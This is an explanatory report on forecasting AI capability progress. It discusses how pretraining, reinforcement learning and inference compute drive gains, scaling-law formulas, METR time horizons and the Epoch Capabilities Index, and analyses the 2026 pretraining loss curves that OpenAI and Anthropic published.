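# Forecasting AI progress when its main driver changes

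## Drivers, trends and what a switch does to a forecast

Forecasting AI progress means estimating how capable artificial intelligence systems will be at a future date. Most forecasters begin with trend extrapolation, in which they plot past results against time, fit a line and extend it. A top-down forecast extends the overall trend without modelling what produces it. A bottom-up forecast starts from the trend's drivers, which are the inputs and techniques behind it, and estimates how fast each is growing and where it will stop.

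The choice between forecasting from drivers and forecasting from trends matters most when the main driver changes, and in AI it has changed more than once. Until about 2024, the largest gains came from bigger training runs on text. Then most of the gains came from reinforcement learning on reasoning problems, together with more computation when models are used. In 2026, gains from training on text sped up again. Anyone who fits a single trend line to those years and extends it assumes that whatever produced the trend will continue, or that something else will replace it in time.

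The arithmetic of an extrapolation can be very simple even when it is hard to decide which rate to extend. Cotra (2026) gives an example in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. In January 2026, the leading model on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, could complete about half of the software tasks that take a human engineer five hours. The task length that leading models could manage at that success rate had been doubling a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing at that pace implied somewhat under 20 hours by the end of 2026. Cotra chose a median of 24 hours because recent doublings might have been quicker, with 20th and 80th percentiles of about 15 and 40 hours. Within weeks, METR estimated about 12 hours for a new model, Claude Opus 4.6. That estimate was noisy, with a confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours, but by early March Cotra considered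 the forecast much too conservative.

### Where capability comes from

These forecasts usually concern the frontier, which is the highest capability score of any model released up to a given date. The frontier can only rise or stay level, and most new models do not raise it.

Pretraining is the first stage of making a model, in which it learns to predict text from a very large body of data. Developers track it with the pretraining loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text it has not seen. Some sources call this log-perplexity.

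In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model attempts tasks whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics problems or code that must pass tests, and is rewarded for success. A reasoning model is trained, largely in this way, to write out its working at length before it answers. The method has driven gains in coding and mathematics, but it is harder to apply where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives the example of choosing a new research direction.

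Inference compute is the computation used to run a model rather than train it. Increasing it can raise scores without further training. In results collected by the research organisation Epoch AI, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 22% of a set of competition mathematics problems without extended working, 47% with an allowance of 16,000 tokens (fragments of words) for working, and 58% with 64,000.

Algorithmic efficiency describes how little training compute a developer needs to reach a fixed capability, given current methods and data. If a new method halves the requirement, the same computers can do the work of twice as many. Researchers multiply the amount of physical compute by algorithmic efficiency to get "effective compute". The term "algorithmic efficiency" is a little misleading, since Epoch AI argues that much of the measured gain may come from better data. The rate of improvement is also very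 uncertain. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the compute needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year, with a range from no fall at all to fiftyfold.

### Two scales for measuring it

A benchmark, meaning a fixed set of test questions, separates models only while they get some questions right and others wrong. Two weak models both score near zero and two strong ones both near 100%, so a single benchmark covers a short stretch of history. Ho and colleagues joined many benchmarks into one scale by borrowing an idea from chess, where a puzzle can have a rating just as a player can. They gave each model *m* a capability *C* and each benchmark *b* a difficulty *D* and a slope *α*, and assumed that

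expected score = σ(*α_b* (*C_m* − *D_b*))

where σ is an S-curve, a function that starts slowly, speeds up and levels off at a ceiling. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. A computer then searches for the values that best reproduce all the known scores at once, and the models that took several benchmarks tie the scale together. Release dates play no part in the fit. The steady rise of the frontier over time is therefore a finding, and the method did not build it in.

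Epoch AI maintains a version of this scale called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which it builds from 41 benchmarks. The zero point and unit are arbitrary. Epoch set them so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. A single score has no meaning alone, but a gain of ten points should represent the same improvement anywhere on the scale, and a change in slope indicates faster or slower progress. The March 2023 version of GPT-4, at about 126 on the ECI, scored 92% on grade-school mathematics and 1% on the competition problems. GPT-5, at 150, scored 87% on the competition problems and 25% on FrontierMath, a much harder set.

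The time horizon uses human working time instead. Kwa and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR first pays skilled professionals to attempt each task and averages their successful times to get the task's length *t*. For some tasks it has no reliable timings and relies on expert estimates. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks, several times each, and fits a curve for the probability of success *p*:

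log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*

The 50% time horizon is the task length at which this curve crosses one half, where log₂ *t* equals *α*/*β*. Progress is naturally measured in doublings of this length. GPT-4's horizon is about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.5's, at the end of 2025, was about 4 hours 49 minutes. These figures describe task difficulty. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns against reading them as the time an agent can work alone, since agents usually finish such tasks several times faster than people do.

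A time horizon is easier to picture than an ECI score, but it covers mostly software work. One of the original paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for operating a computer by sight. The same author points out that any task a program can grade can also be used for reinforcement learning, so the test tasks resemble those on which that driver works best. METR's latest revision, which Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, partly addresses this by adding longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that the exponential growth continued, but when models had to design new AI evaluations, METR's staff judged none of the results useful.

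Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) refits METR's data with a more flexible curve and finds that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ little in difficulty for AI. A rise from 3 to 30 minutes is thus much easier than a rise from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. Progress would appear to speed up as models passed through the easier range, even if nothing about their development had changed.

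The slope of METR's time horizon trend is more dependable for forecasting than any single horizon value. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human timings and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, while a systematic error could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could also change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger professionals, a bias that remains untested.

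The two scales agree fairly well. Ho and colleagues found that their capability score predicts the logarithm of the time horizon with an R² of 0.85. When the ECI launched, five points corresponded to roughly one doubling of the time horizon, so linear growth in the ECI means exponential growth in the time horizon.

### Drivers, switches and changes of measure

A driver is an input or technique whose growth accounts for part of the rise in AI capability. The dominant driver is the one that accounts for the largest part over a stated period. A driver's contribution is the difference between how much frontier capability rose and how much it would have risen if that driver had stayed at its starting level.

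The contributions of different drivers can overlap. Epoch AI describes an experiment that compared the Transformer, the design behind current language models, with the older LSTM. The Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ training operations and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. A developer who adopts the new design and also trains on a larger scale therefore gets a gain that neither step would have given alone. If that gain is credited in full to both drivers, their contributions add up to more than the total, so a claim that one driver was dominant depends on the period and on how the claimant divided the shared gain.

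A driver switch happens when a different driver becomes dominant, whether or not the old one still contributes. Sometimes the new driver replaces the old one as it fades, and the overall rate of progress may stay the same. In other cases the old driver continues at the same rate and the new one adds to it, so overall progress must be faster for as long as both last. A forecaster who mistakes an addition for a replacement will underestimate progress.

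A trend can also change because the way of measuring it changed. When METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks in January, the estimated growth trend changed slightly. Soon afterwards, METR (2026) corrected a modelling mistake, which cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less. This flattened the slope slightly, although the models were as capable as before. The ECI has a milder form of the problem, because each new batch of results can shift the scores of old models. Forecasters can guard against this by scoring the same old models on both versions of a measure before looking for a cause in the technology.

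### The missing premise

With these terms, the case for a coming slowdown takes three lines.

1. Driver D produced the trend.
2. D will slow.
3. Therefore the trend will slow.

The conclusion also requires that nothing replaces D, which even good evidence about D cannot establish. For example, if new training text is going to run out, that limits pretraining but doesn't show how much a technique that needs no new text might add. Replacement can also be partial. If D's contribution falls by some number of points a year, the overall rate falls only if new drivers and any acceleration in the remaining ones together add less than that.

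Optimists who argue that the trend will outlast its current driver because it outlasted earlier ones also have an assumption to defend, which is that a new driver will arrive soon enough and add enough to sustain the trend. The chance per year of a driver switch is called the hazard rate. Optimists need both a high hazard rate and large contributions from new drivers, whereas pessimists need only one of these to be low.

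Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their extrapolation leaves out the drivers of the trend. They say slower growth in computing could pull the frontier below the line, and AI's help with AI research could push it above. They also ran a backtest, fitting a line to only the data available at the start of September 2024. That line would have slightly underestimated the frontier over the following year, probably because of reasoning models, which set every later frontier record in their data. They deliberately chose that date as the worst case because the new driver was just arriving, so the small error is weak evidence of how such lines usually perform.

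### An invented example

Suppose driver A alone has been adding 6 points a year to a capability index. Starting at year 0, when the index is at 100, driver B adds another 8 points a year for two years. The index rises 14 points a year and reaches 128 at year 2. B is dominant during those two years, contributing 8 of every 14 points. The table shows what can happen after year 2.

| After year 2 | Points a year | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 8 |
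|---|---|---|---|---|
| B runs out, A continues | 6 | 134 | 146 | 164 |
| A successor matches B, A continues | 14 | 142 | 170 | 212 |
| B runs out, A fades to 2 points | 2 | 130 | 134 | 140 |
| A successor matches B, A fades to 2 points | 10 | 138 | 158 | 188 |
| *For comparison: B never arrived* | 6 | 118 | 130 | 148 |

If B runs out and A continues, the index returns to its old slope but stays 16 points above the path it would have followed without B. This is a level shift, a one-off jump, although here it took two years. If a successor matches B, the index keeps rising by 14 points a year, and its distance from the old path keeps growing. This is a slope change. Statisticians call either kind of lasting change a trend break. The handover from B to its successor is also a driver switch, but it does not show in the index, so a smooth trend is no evidence that its driver stayed the same.

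When B runs out and A fades as well, the index at year 5 is still higher than it would have been if B had never arrived and A had kept its pace. The two paths meet at 136 in year 6, and by year 8 the index is 8 points behind. A forecaster who checked only the level at year 5 would conclude that B had brought a lasting benefit and miss the decline in A.

All four futures share the same record up to year 2. Extending the last two years gives 170 at year 5, which is right only if A holds and a successor matches B. Extending A's old rate gives 146, which is right only if A holds and B leaves no successor. If the record starts four years before B, the average over all six years is about 8.7 points a year, and extending it gives 154, which matches none of the four futures. That average mixes two regimes, which are periods with different trend parameters. A forecaster who never mentions drivers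 still makes an assumption about them by choosing how many years to fit.

If these were ECI points, at five points per doubling of time horizon, the 36-point gap between the highest and lowest outcomes at year 5 would be 7.2 doublings. If a model had a time horizon of one hour in the lowest outcome, it would have a horizon of nearly 150 hours in the highest.

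## How pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference compute each buy capability

A driver's contribution to AI progress depends on how fast its input grows and how much capability each increase adds. For pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference, the main input is compute, and the returns diminish. Researchers therefore usually plot results against the logarithm of compute and estimate the gain from a tenfold increase. That gain differs between the three drivers, as does the way developers pay for the extra compute.

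### Pretraining

A pretraining run repeats one exercise trillions of times. The model reads a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training program compares these probabilities with the token that did come next, works out how each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) contributed to the error, and shifts them all slightly to reduce it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, put the cost at about two operations per parameter for reading a token and four more for the correction. Training a model with *N* parameters on *D* tokens therefore takes compute of about

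*C* ≈ 6*ND*

They also found that the loss follows power laws. When only one factor limits a model, the loss is proportional to 1/*N*^0.076, 1/*D*^0.095 or 1/*C*^0.050, so ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or about 0.89. Some of these trends spanned more than seven orders of magnitude.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) recommended using most of any increase in compute for a larger model, so that ten times the compute would mean 5.4 times the parameters but only 1.9 times the text. This advice turned out to be wrong. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reported on more than 400 training runs and concluded that parameters and text should grow at the same rate. Its test case, Chinchilla, used the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and four times the text, and clearly outperformed it. *Agentic Large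 Language Models* (2026) traces the 2020 paper's error to extrapolating from the first part of training runs that had not yet converged.

The Chinchilla paper also gave a formula for the loss, but its fitting program had stopped too early. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered the data from a published chart and refitted it:

*L* = 1.8172 + 482.01/*N*^0.3478 + 2085.43/*D*^0.3658

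The first term is the part of the loss that neither a larger model nor more text can remove. The second is the loss added because the model is finite, and the third is the loss added because the text is finite. If we put Chinchilla's size into the formula and then increase parameters and text equally, we get the following.

| Training compute (operations) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss | Fall in loss |
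|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.9 × 10²³ | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 1.974 | |
| 5.9 × 10²⁴ | 221 billion | 4.4 trillion | 1.921 | 0.053 |
| 5.9 × 10²⁵ | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 1.886 | 0.035 |

Each tenfold increase in compute removes about a third of the loss that remains above the floor, so each step lowers the loss by about two thirds as much as the one before. If the developer has no more text and uses all the added compute for more parameters, the two steps lower the loss by 0.045 and 0.020 instead, because the third term doesn't change. The formula assumes that the model trains on each token once. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) finds that when fresh text is scarce, spending more compute on the same text still lowers the loss substantially, so a shortage of text reduces the gains from compute less abruptly than this calculation implies.

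A user can't easily tell what a 0.053 fall in loss means in practice. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) instead relates pretraining compute to benchmark accuracy, by fitting an S-curve to the best accuracy that models reach after all later training. On four of six tasks, the curve stayed fairly stable from one generation of models to the next, so a forecaster could have predicted attainable accuracy well from pretraining compute alone. In mathematics, the curve kept moving up, so newer models scored higher with the same pretraining compute, and a forecast based on that compute alone would have been much too low.

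Better technique can replace compute. Under the refitted formula, a developer who kept Gopher's ratio of text to parameters would need about 1.9 times the compute to match Chinchilla's loss. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports a larger gain. After nine months of work on architecture, optimisation and data, Meta could match the capability of Llama 4 Maverick, its previous model, with less than a tenth of the compute. That gain is equivalent to about one row of the table, with no additional hardware.

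### Reinforcement learning

Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, started with a pretrained model. They gave it 48 mathematics problems at a time and had it attempt each one 16 times. A program scored the attempts. The training program then subtracted each problem's average score from the scores of its attempts and adjusted the model's parameters to make the tokens in above-average attempts more likely.

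If 4 of the 16 attempts are right, each correct one gets +0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 are right, or all are wrong, every attempt gets zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. The method therefore depends on pretraining to produce a model that sometimes succeeds. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time has a 15% chance of at least one success in 16 attempts. At a success rate of 0.1%, the chance is 1.6%, and nearly all the computation is wasted. Problems also stop being useful once the model has mastered them, so Khatri and colleagues permanently removed any that it solved at least 90% of the time.

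They found that the success rate *R* on held-out problems follows a saturating curve in training compute *C*:

*R* = *R₀* + (*A* − *R₀*) / (1 + (*C_mid* / *C*)^*B*)

Here *R₀* is the success rate at the start, *A* is the ceiling, *C_mid* is the compute at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve climbs. For ScaleRL, the paper's best recipe, the ceiling was 0.61 and *B* was about 2. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model starts at 20% and reaches the halfway point at 10,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip). The curve then gives 20.4% at 1,000 GPU-hours, 40.5% at 10,000, 60.6% at 100,000 and 61.0% at a million. Someone with only the first three results would see a straight line of 20 points per tenfold increase in compute, and would expect about 81% at a million GPU-hours.

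Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a training run on a model with 8 billion parameters, and the next 50,000 closely followed its prediction. This is good evidence for extrapolating over one doubling of compute, on problems like those used in training. But the ceiling, *A*, is specific to one model and one training recipe. In one comparison, calculating the model's output probabilities more precisely raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. Longer reasoning during training slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, and a larger model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Forecasters therefore shouldn't treat *A* as the limit of reinforcement learning.

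Later studies often replace the S-curve with a straight line in log compute, because their runs end before the curve flattens. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared the two. Both fitted the first 200 training steps with an average R² above 0.99. When the runs continued to nearly twice the compute, a model training on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while one training on mathematics and code levelled off as the S-curve predicted. A forecaster therefore cannot tell from a close fit to past data whether saturation is near.

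Researchers also disagree about what reinforcement learning does to a model, and the answer affects how much it can improve a model without better pretraining. One view is that it makes rare successes reliable and adds nothing new. The main evidence for this view, as *Primitives and Paths* (2026) describes it, is that a reasoning model beats its base model when each has a few attempts, but the base model often catches up when both have many. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training most often raised success on a single attempt but lowered the share of problems solved within 1,024 attempts. On a planning task where the base model rarely succeeded, however, training raised both figures, from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. The team shows that changing only how often a model uses its existing strategies can produce either result.

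Chess allows more detailed study because researchers can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, then applied reinforcement learning to chess puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already preferred. On hard ones, it sometimes strengthened correct moves that had started with a probability below 5%, but it also strengthened wrong moves. Models with lower pretraining loss scored higher after the same amount of reinforcement learning, and those that had seen more pretraining text improved faster. The same pattern appeared in a 1-billion-parameter language model trained on mathematics.

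Compute is also a cruder measure of input in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because two developers who use the same amount can get quite different results depending on which problems they supply and how many attempts the model makes at each. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) finds that the best number of attempts per problem grows with the compute budget and then levels off. For agents, which act through tools over many steps, *How Data Scales in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that adding new environments helps more than adding tasks, and adding tasks helps more than adding attempts at the same tasks. Balancing the three made training up to 1.7 times as compute-efficient as the usual practice of generating more attempts.

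### Inference compute

A developer can use more computation to run a finished model in several ways. The simplest is to let the model reason for longer, so it can abandon an approach that fails. In repeated sampling, the model makes many independent attempts, and a checking program or a majority vote selects one. Parallel agents work on a problem at the same time and combine their results. Meta found that its parallel agents scored higher than a single agent that took about as long to respond, although running more agents uses more computation.

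If a reliable checker can identify correct answers, a model that succeeds with probability *p* on each attempt will solve a problem within *k* attempts with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. Suppose a benchmark has four equal groups of problems, which the model solves on 50%, 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of attempts. One attempt at each problem gives an overall score of 14%. Ten attempts give 36%, a hundred give 61% and a thousand give 85%. Each tenfold increase adds about 24 points because it brings another group of problems within reach. This is one way that roughly logarithmic returns can arise, and they last only as long as there are harder problems that the model can occasionally solve.

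When OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, it published two charts in which scores on AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose roughly in line with the logarithm of compute. One chart varied reinforcement learning compute and the other varied inference compute. Toby Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares their slopes. A hundredfold increase in inference compute raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning compute raised it only from about 33% to 66%. A later chart, covering o1 and its successor o3, showed the score rising from 26% to 88% as reinforcement learning compute increased ten-thousandfold.

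These figures imply a gain of 30 points for each tenfold increase in inference compute and about 16 for each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute. Going from 20% to 80% through reinforcement learning alone would then take between 4,000 and 7,500 times the compute. Ord rounds this to 10,000, which gives the rule that reinforcement learning needs twice as many tenfold increases as inference for the same gain. Ord's comparison with pretraining is rougher. Earlier studies suggested that 100 times the training compute improves performance about as much as 1,000 times the inference compute. By the same rule, matching that gain through reinforcement learning would take a million times the compute.

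Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that inference is often more efficient than reinforcement learning for tasks that a model can already solve. But it objects that Ord's slopes come from a few points on charts with no absolute compute figures, and that better algorithms can change them. In the ScaleRL study, the best recipe had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a common older method. Doubling the reinforcement learning slope would close Ord's gap, so that a tenfold increase in either kind of compute would give the same gain. Those experiments were much smaller than o1's training, so they don't establish that the gap has closed. But they show that the 10,000 figure reflects OpenAI's methods at a particular time, which makes it a poor constant to build into a long forecast.

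Newer agents also show diminishing returns on tasks much longer than a competition problem. In *When Agents Slow Down*, Liu, Mang and colleagues (2026) gave four systems, including Claude Code with Opus 4.8 and Codex with GPT-5.5, up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 open-ended problems. Because the problems had different scoring scales, they compared each system's best solution at different budgets and converted the wins and losses into Elo ratings, as in chess.

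Repeated sampling provides a neat baseline for such ratings. If someone draws *n* attempts and then another *m*, all from the same distribution, the best of the whole collection is equally likely to be any of them. The first group therefore wins with probability *n*/(*n* + *m*). In the Elo system, this corresponds to a lead of

400 log₁₀(*n*/*m*)

Every tenfold increase in independent attempts adds exactly 400 points, whatever the task. Several of the agents initially beat this rate because they could build on their earlier work. Across the pooled problems, all four had fallen below it by the largest budgets, so at that stage starting again would have gained more points than carrying on.

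The best way to use inference compute therefore depends on how much there is. On one packing puzzle, Liu and colleagues split 100 million tokens into three parallel sessions, ending each at about the point where its returns fell to the baseline. This scored 264 Elo points above one long session and 355 above ten short ones, or wins in about 82% and 89% of comparisons. On programming-contest tasks that take days, the strongest human contestants, unlike the agents, kept improving at an increasing rate on a logarithmic scale, and they overtook the agents. An agent that kept learning during a long task could gain considerably more from inference compute than current trends suggest.

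### Paying once and paying at every use

A developer pays for pretraining and reinforcement learning once per model, however many people use it, while longer reasoning or additional attempts add to the cost of each use. Reinforcement learning can reduce that recurring cost. For example, a model that solves a problem on 10% of attempts needs nine attempts, and a checker to identify a correct answer, to reach a 61% chance of success. If training raises its single-attempt success rate to 61%, each later use needs one attempt instead of nine.

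Developers make a similar trade in pretraining. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of training compute, but as *Agentic Large Language Models* explains, developers often train small models on far more text to make them cheap to run. By the refitted formula, a model with 35 billion parameters matches Chinchilla's loss if it trains on 3.6 trillion tokens. It uses 30% more compute than Chinchilla in training, but half as much for each token it processes afterwards. The savings offset the extra training compute after about 2.5 trillion tokens, ignoring any difference in price between training and inference compute.

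Whether reinforcement learning or inference is the cheaper way to gain capability depends on how much the developer already spends on each. Ord estimates that a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning matches a threefold increase in inference. Suppose a pretraining run costs 100 units, and serving the model over its lifetime costs another 100. If reinforcement learning costs 1 unit, multiplying it by ten adds 9 units, while tripling inference adds 200. If reinforcement learning already costs 100 units, the same tenfold increase adds 900, so tripling inference is much cheaper. The two increases cost the same when the developer already spends about 22 units on reinforcement learning.

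Laboratories started with little reinforcement learning compute relative to pretraining. Khatri and colleagues note that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early open reasoning model, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning compute from there would have raised total training compute by about a third. A second tenfold increase would have multiplied the new total by about 3.5. Ord argued in November 2025 that the early stage, when large increases in reinforcement learning added little to total compute, was nearly over. That conclusion is more robust than his exact exchange rate, because it depends only on a small starting share and repeated tenfold growth.

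Epoch AI estimates that the inference cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls five- to tenfold a year. To score about 27% on FrontierMath, o4-mini used around 43 million tokens in April 2025, and GPT-5.2 used around 5 million that December. Allowing for GPT-5.2's higher price per token, the cost fell to about a third in eight months. If costs fell tenfold a year, a task that costs $50,000 today would cost $500 in two years. Training can also directly reduce the number of tokens a model needs. When Meta penalised long reasoning during reinforcement learning, its model first improved on some tests by reasoning for longer, then learned to solve problems with far fewer tokens. A new capability can still be expensive at first, so forecasts should separate the date when a system can do something at any price from the date when most users can afford it.

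### Where the next dollar goes

Developers have an incentive to spend where the next dollar buys the most capability, which need not be on the driver that has given the most so far, or the one with the steepest curve. Suppose that pretraining adds 10 points to a capability index for every tenfold increase in spending on it, and that reinforcement learning adds only 5. With spending *x* on pretraining and *y* on reinforcement learning,

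capability = 10 log₁₀ *x* + 5 log₁₀ *y* + a constant

If a laboratory has spent 100 units on pretraining and 1 on reinforcement learning, one more unit of pretraining adds 10 log₁₀(101/100), or 0.04 points, while one more unit of reinforcement learning adds 5 log₁₀(2/1), or 1.5 points. Reinforcement learning is the weaker driver, but the extra unit adds 35 times as much there because the laboratory has hardly used it.

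If the laboratory keeps its pretraining as it is, the best plan is to put all new money into reinforcement learning until spending there reaches 50 units. At that point, another unit adds about 0.04 points whether it goes to pretraining or reinforcement learning, and the laboratory should then increase spending on both in proportion.

| Stage | Pretraining spending | Reinforcement learning spending | Points from pretraining | Points from reinforcement learning |
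|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 100 | 1 | | |
| After catching up | 100 | 50 | 0 | 8.5 |
| After a tenfold budget increase | 1,000 | 500 | 10 | 5 |

Pretraining loses its dominance in the first stage and regains it in the second, although neither curve has changed. After the first stage, pretraining still worked but had become a worse use of the next dollar, so an observer might have concluded that it had stopped working.

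The change of driver also distorts the overall trend. If the total budget triples every year, the first stage lasts just over four months and adds points at a rate of about 24 a year. The second stage lasts two years and adds about 7 a year. Pretraining alone would have added just under 5 a year. The new driver therefore brings a short burst of progress followed by a smaller lasting improvement, and a forecaster who extrapolates from the burst will predict more than three times the actual rate. Real laboratories need time to build training environments and learn to run the new method at scale, so their burst would be longer and less steep.

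Better techniques can also make a driver dominant again without increasing its share of the budget. In this model, making pretraining ten times as efficient, as Meta did, adds 10 points at the same spending. The best split of the budget stays the same because each further tenfold increase in pretraining still adds 10 points.

The two drivers interact, although the model treats them as independent. In the chess experiments of Shen and colleagues, more pretraining improved the starting point for reinforcement learning and also made performance rise faster with additional reinforcement learning. With small budgets, it was best to use almost all the compute for pretraining. As the budget grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% in a model with 20 million parameters. Those shares maximised success on a single attempt. When success on any of 16 attempts counted, more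 pretraining was often the better use of compute, so which driver a developer should fund next can also depend on how many attempts it expects to pay for at the time of use.

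## Finding out which driver moved the frontier from 2022 to 2026

In November 2024, several news organisations reported that larger pretraining runs were improving models less than AI companies had expected. According to The Information, OpenAI's next large model, code-named Orion, improved on GPT-4 by less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Bloomberg reported similar problems at Google and Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that results from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. OpenAI had released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, that September. Many observers concluded that pretraining had stopped working and that reinforcement learning had replaced it.

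The reports left open what exactly had disappointed. Perhaps the loss had stopped falling as the scaling laws predicted, in which case the driver really was running out. Or perhaps the loss had fallen on schedule and the resulting model was simply not worth its cost. Outsiders couldn't check, because the leading companies no longer published their losses. Measured capability, meanwhile, was speeding up. Epoch AI dates a faster trend in its index to early 2024, which was when people were saying that pretraining had hit a wall, as Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*

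A year later, however, Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI and Google both credited better pretraining for part of the gains in their newest models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. Google's statement surprised some people in the field, who had thought developers had little left to gain from pretraining.

### OpenAI's loss record

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the pretraining loss of the company's models going back to GPT-3.5 in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki also argued that developers should track loss and use it to set shared safety limits.

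Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model reads the first three words and assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next token. The evaluator does the same for every token in the test text, takes the negative natural logarithm of each probability *p* and averages over all *n* tokens:

*L* = −(1/*n*) Σ ln *p_i*

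Reversing the logarithm gives the probability that the model typically assigned to the correct token. GPT-3.5's loss was about 0.99, which corresponds to 37%. GPT-4's was about 0.91, or 40%, and by the end of the record the loss was below 0.8, or just over 45%.

The test text was a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company kept out of training. Private code is a sensible choice because a model can't have memorised it from the web. But the sample contains only code, and OpenAI acknowledges that it is small.

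Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that the loss hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. The exception was GPT-4.5, a larger model from early 2025, which had a lower loss. Improvement resumed with GPT-5.3, and GPT-5.5 roughly matched GPT-4.5. The loss then fell well below that of any earlier model in the series.

At METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two joined straight lines to the data, leaving out an unreleased internal model:

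- before February 2026, the loss falls by 0.022 a year
- after February 2026, it falls by 0.156 a year

The second rate is 7.1 times the first. Nine months at the new rate lower the loss by about 0.12, which would have taken more than five years at the old rate. The exact ratio is unreliable because the fit estimates a starting level, two slopes and a breakpoint from at most 13 models. METR now estimates a four- to tenfold acceleration, depending on how the trend is fitted, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on the Swedish news site Techkoll.

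Describing the record with two lines also hides the fast progress at its start. GPT-3.5 dates from 2022 and GPT-4 from March 2023, so the loss fell by 0.08 in a year or less, which is at least half the 2026 rate. A forecaster could equally read the record as rapid progress, a long flat stretch and then rapid progress again. That reading makes 2026 look less unprecedented, though it rests on a single pair of models.

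A flat loss doesn't prove that pretraining research stood still, either. A developer that finds a more efficient method can use it to reach the same loss with a smaller, cheaper model. That may be why OpenAI could claim better pretraining for GPT-5.2 while the model's loss remained close to GPT-4's. Raschka, who thinks pretraining never plateaued and just got less attention than reinforcement learning, would like to see the same chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. It would show whether OpenAI was reaching the same loss with less compute.

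### Comparing models with the same loss

Anthropic replied within two weeks. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer and first author of the 2020 scaling-law paper, published the company's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agrees that loss is an excellent research tool and can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But developers measure it before reinforcement learning begins, so nothing that happens later can affect it.

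That limitation helps with attribution, because if two models have the same pretraining loss but different capabilities, something other than the loss must account for the difference. *Anthropic の研究* (2026), from the Japanese technology site oaoage, reproduces Kaplan's examples, which pair approximate losses with scores on AECI, Anthropic's version of the ECI. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 on both indices.

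| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, the index rose by 22 points and the loss fell by 0.002. We can roughly estimate the effect of that fall from GPT-4.5, whose loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's and whose score was 10 points higher. At that rate, a fall of 0.002 adds less than one point. Reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and other work after pretraining therefore account for about 21 of the 22 points. This estimate probably overstates pretraining's contribution, because some of GPT-4.5's gain must have come from better training after pretraining.

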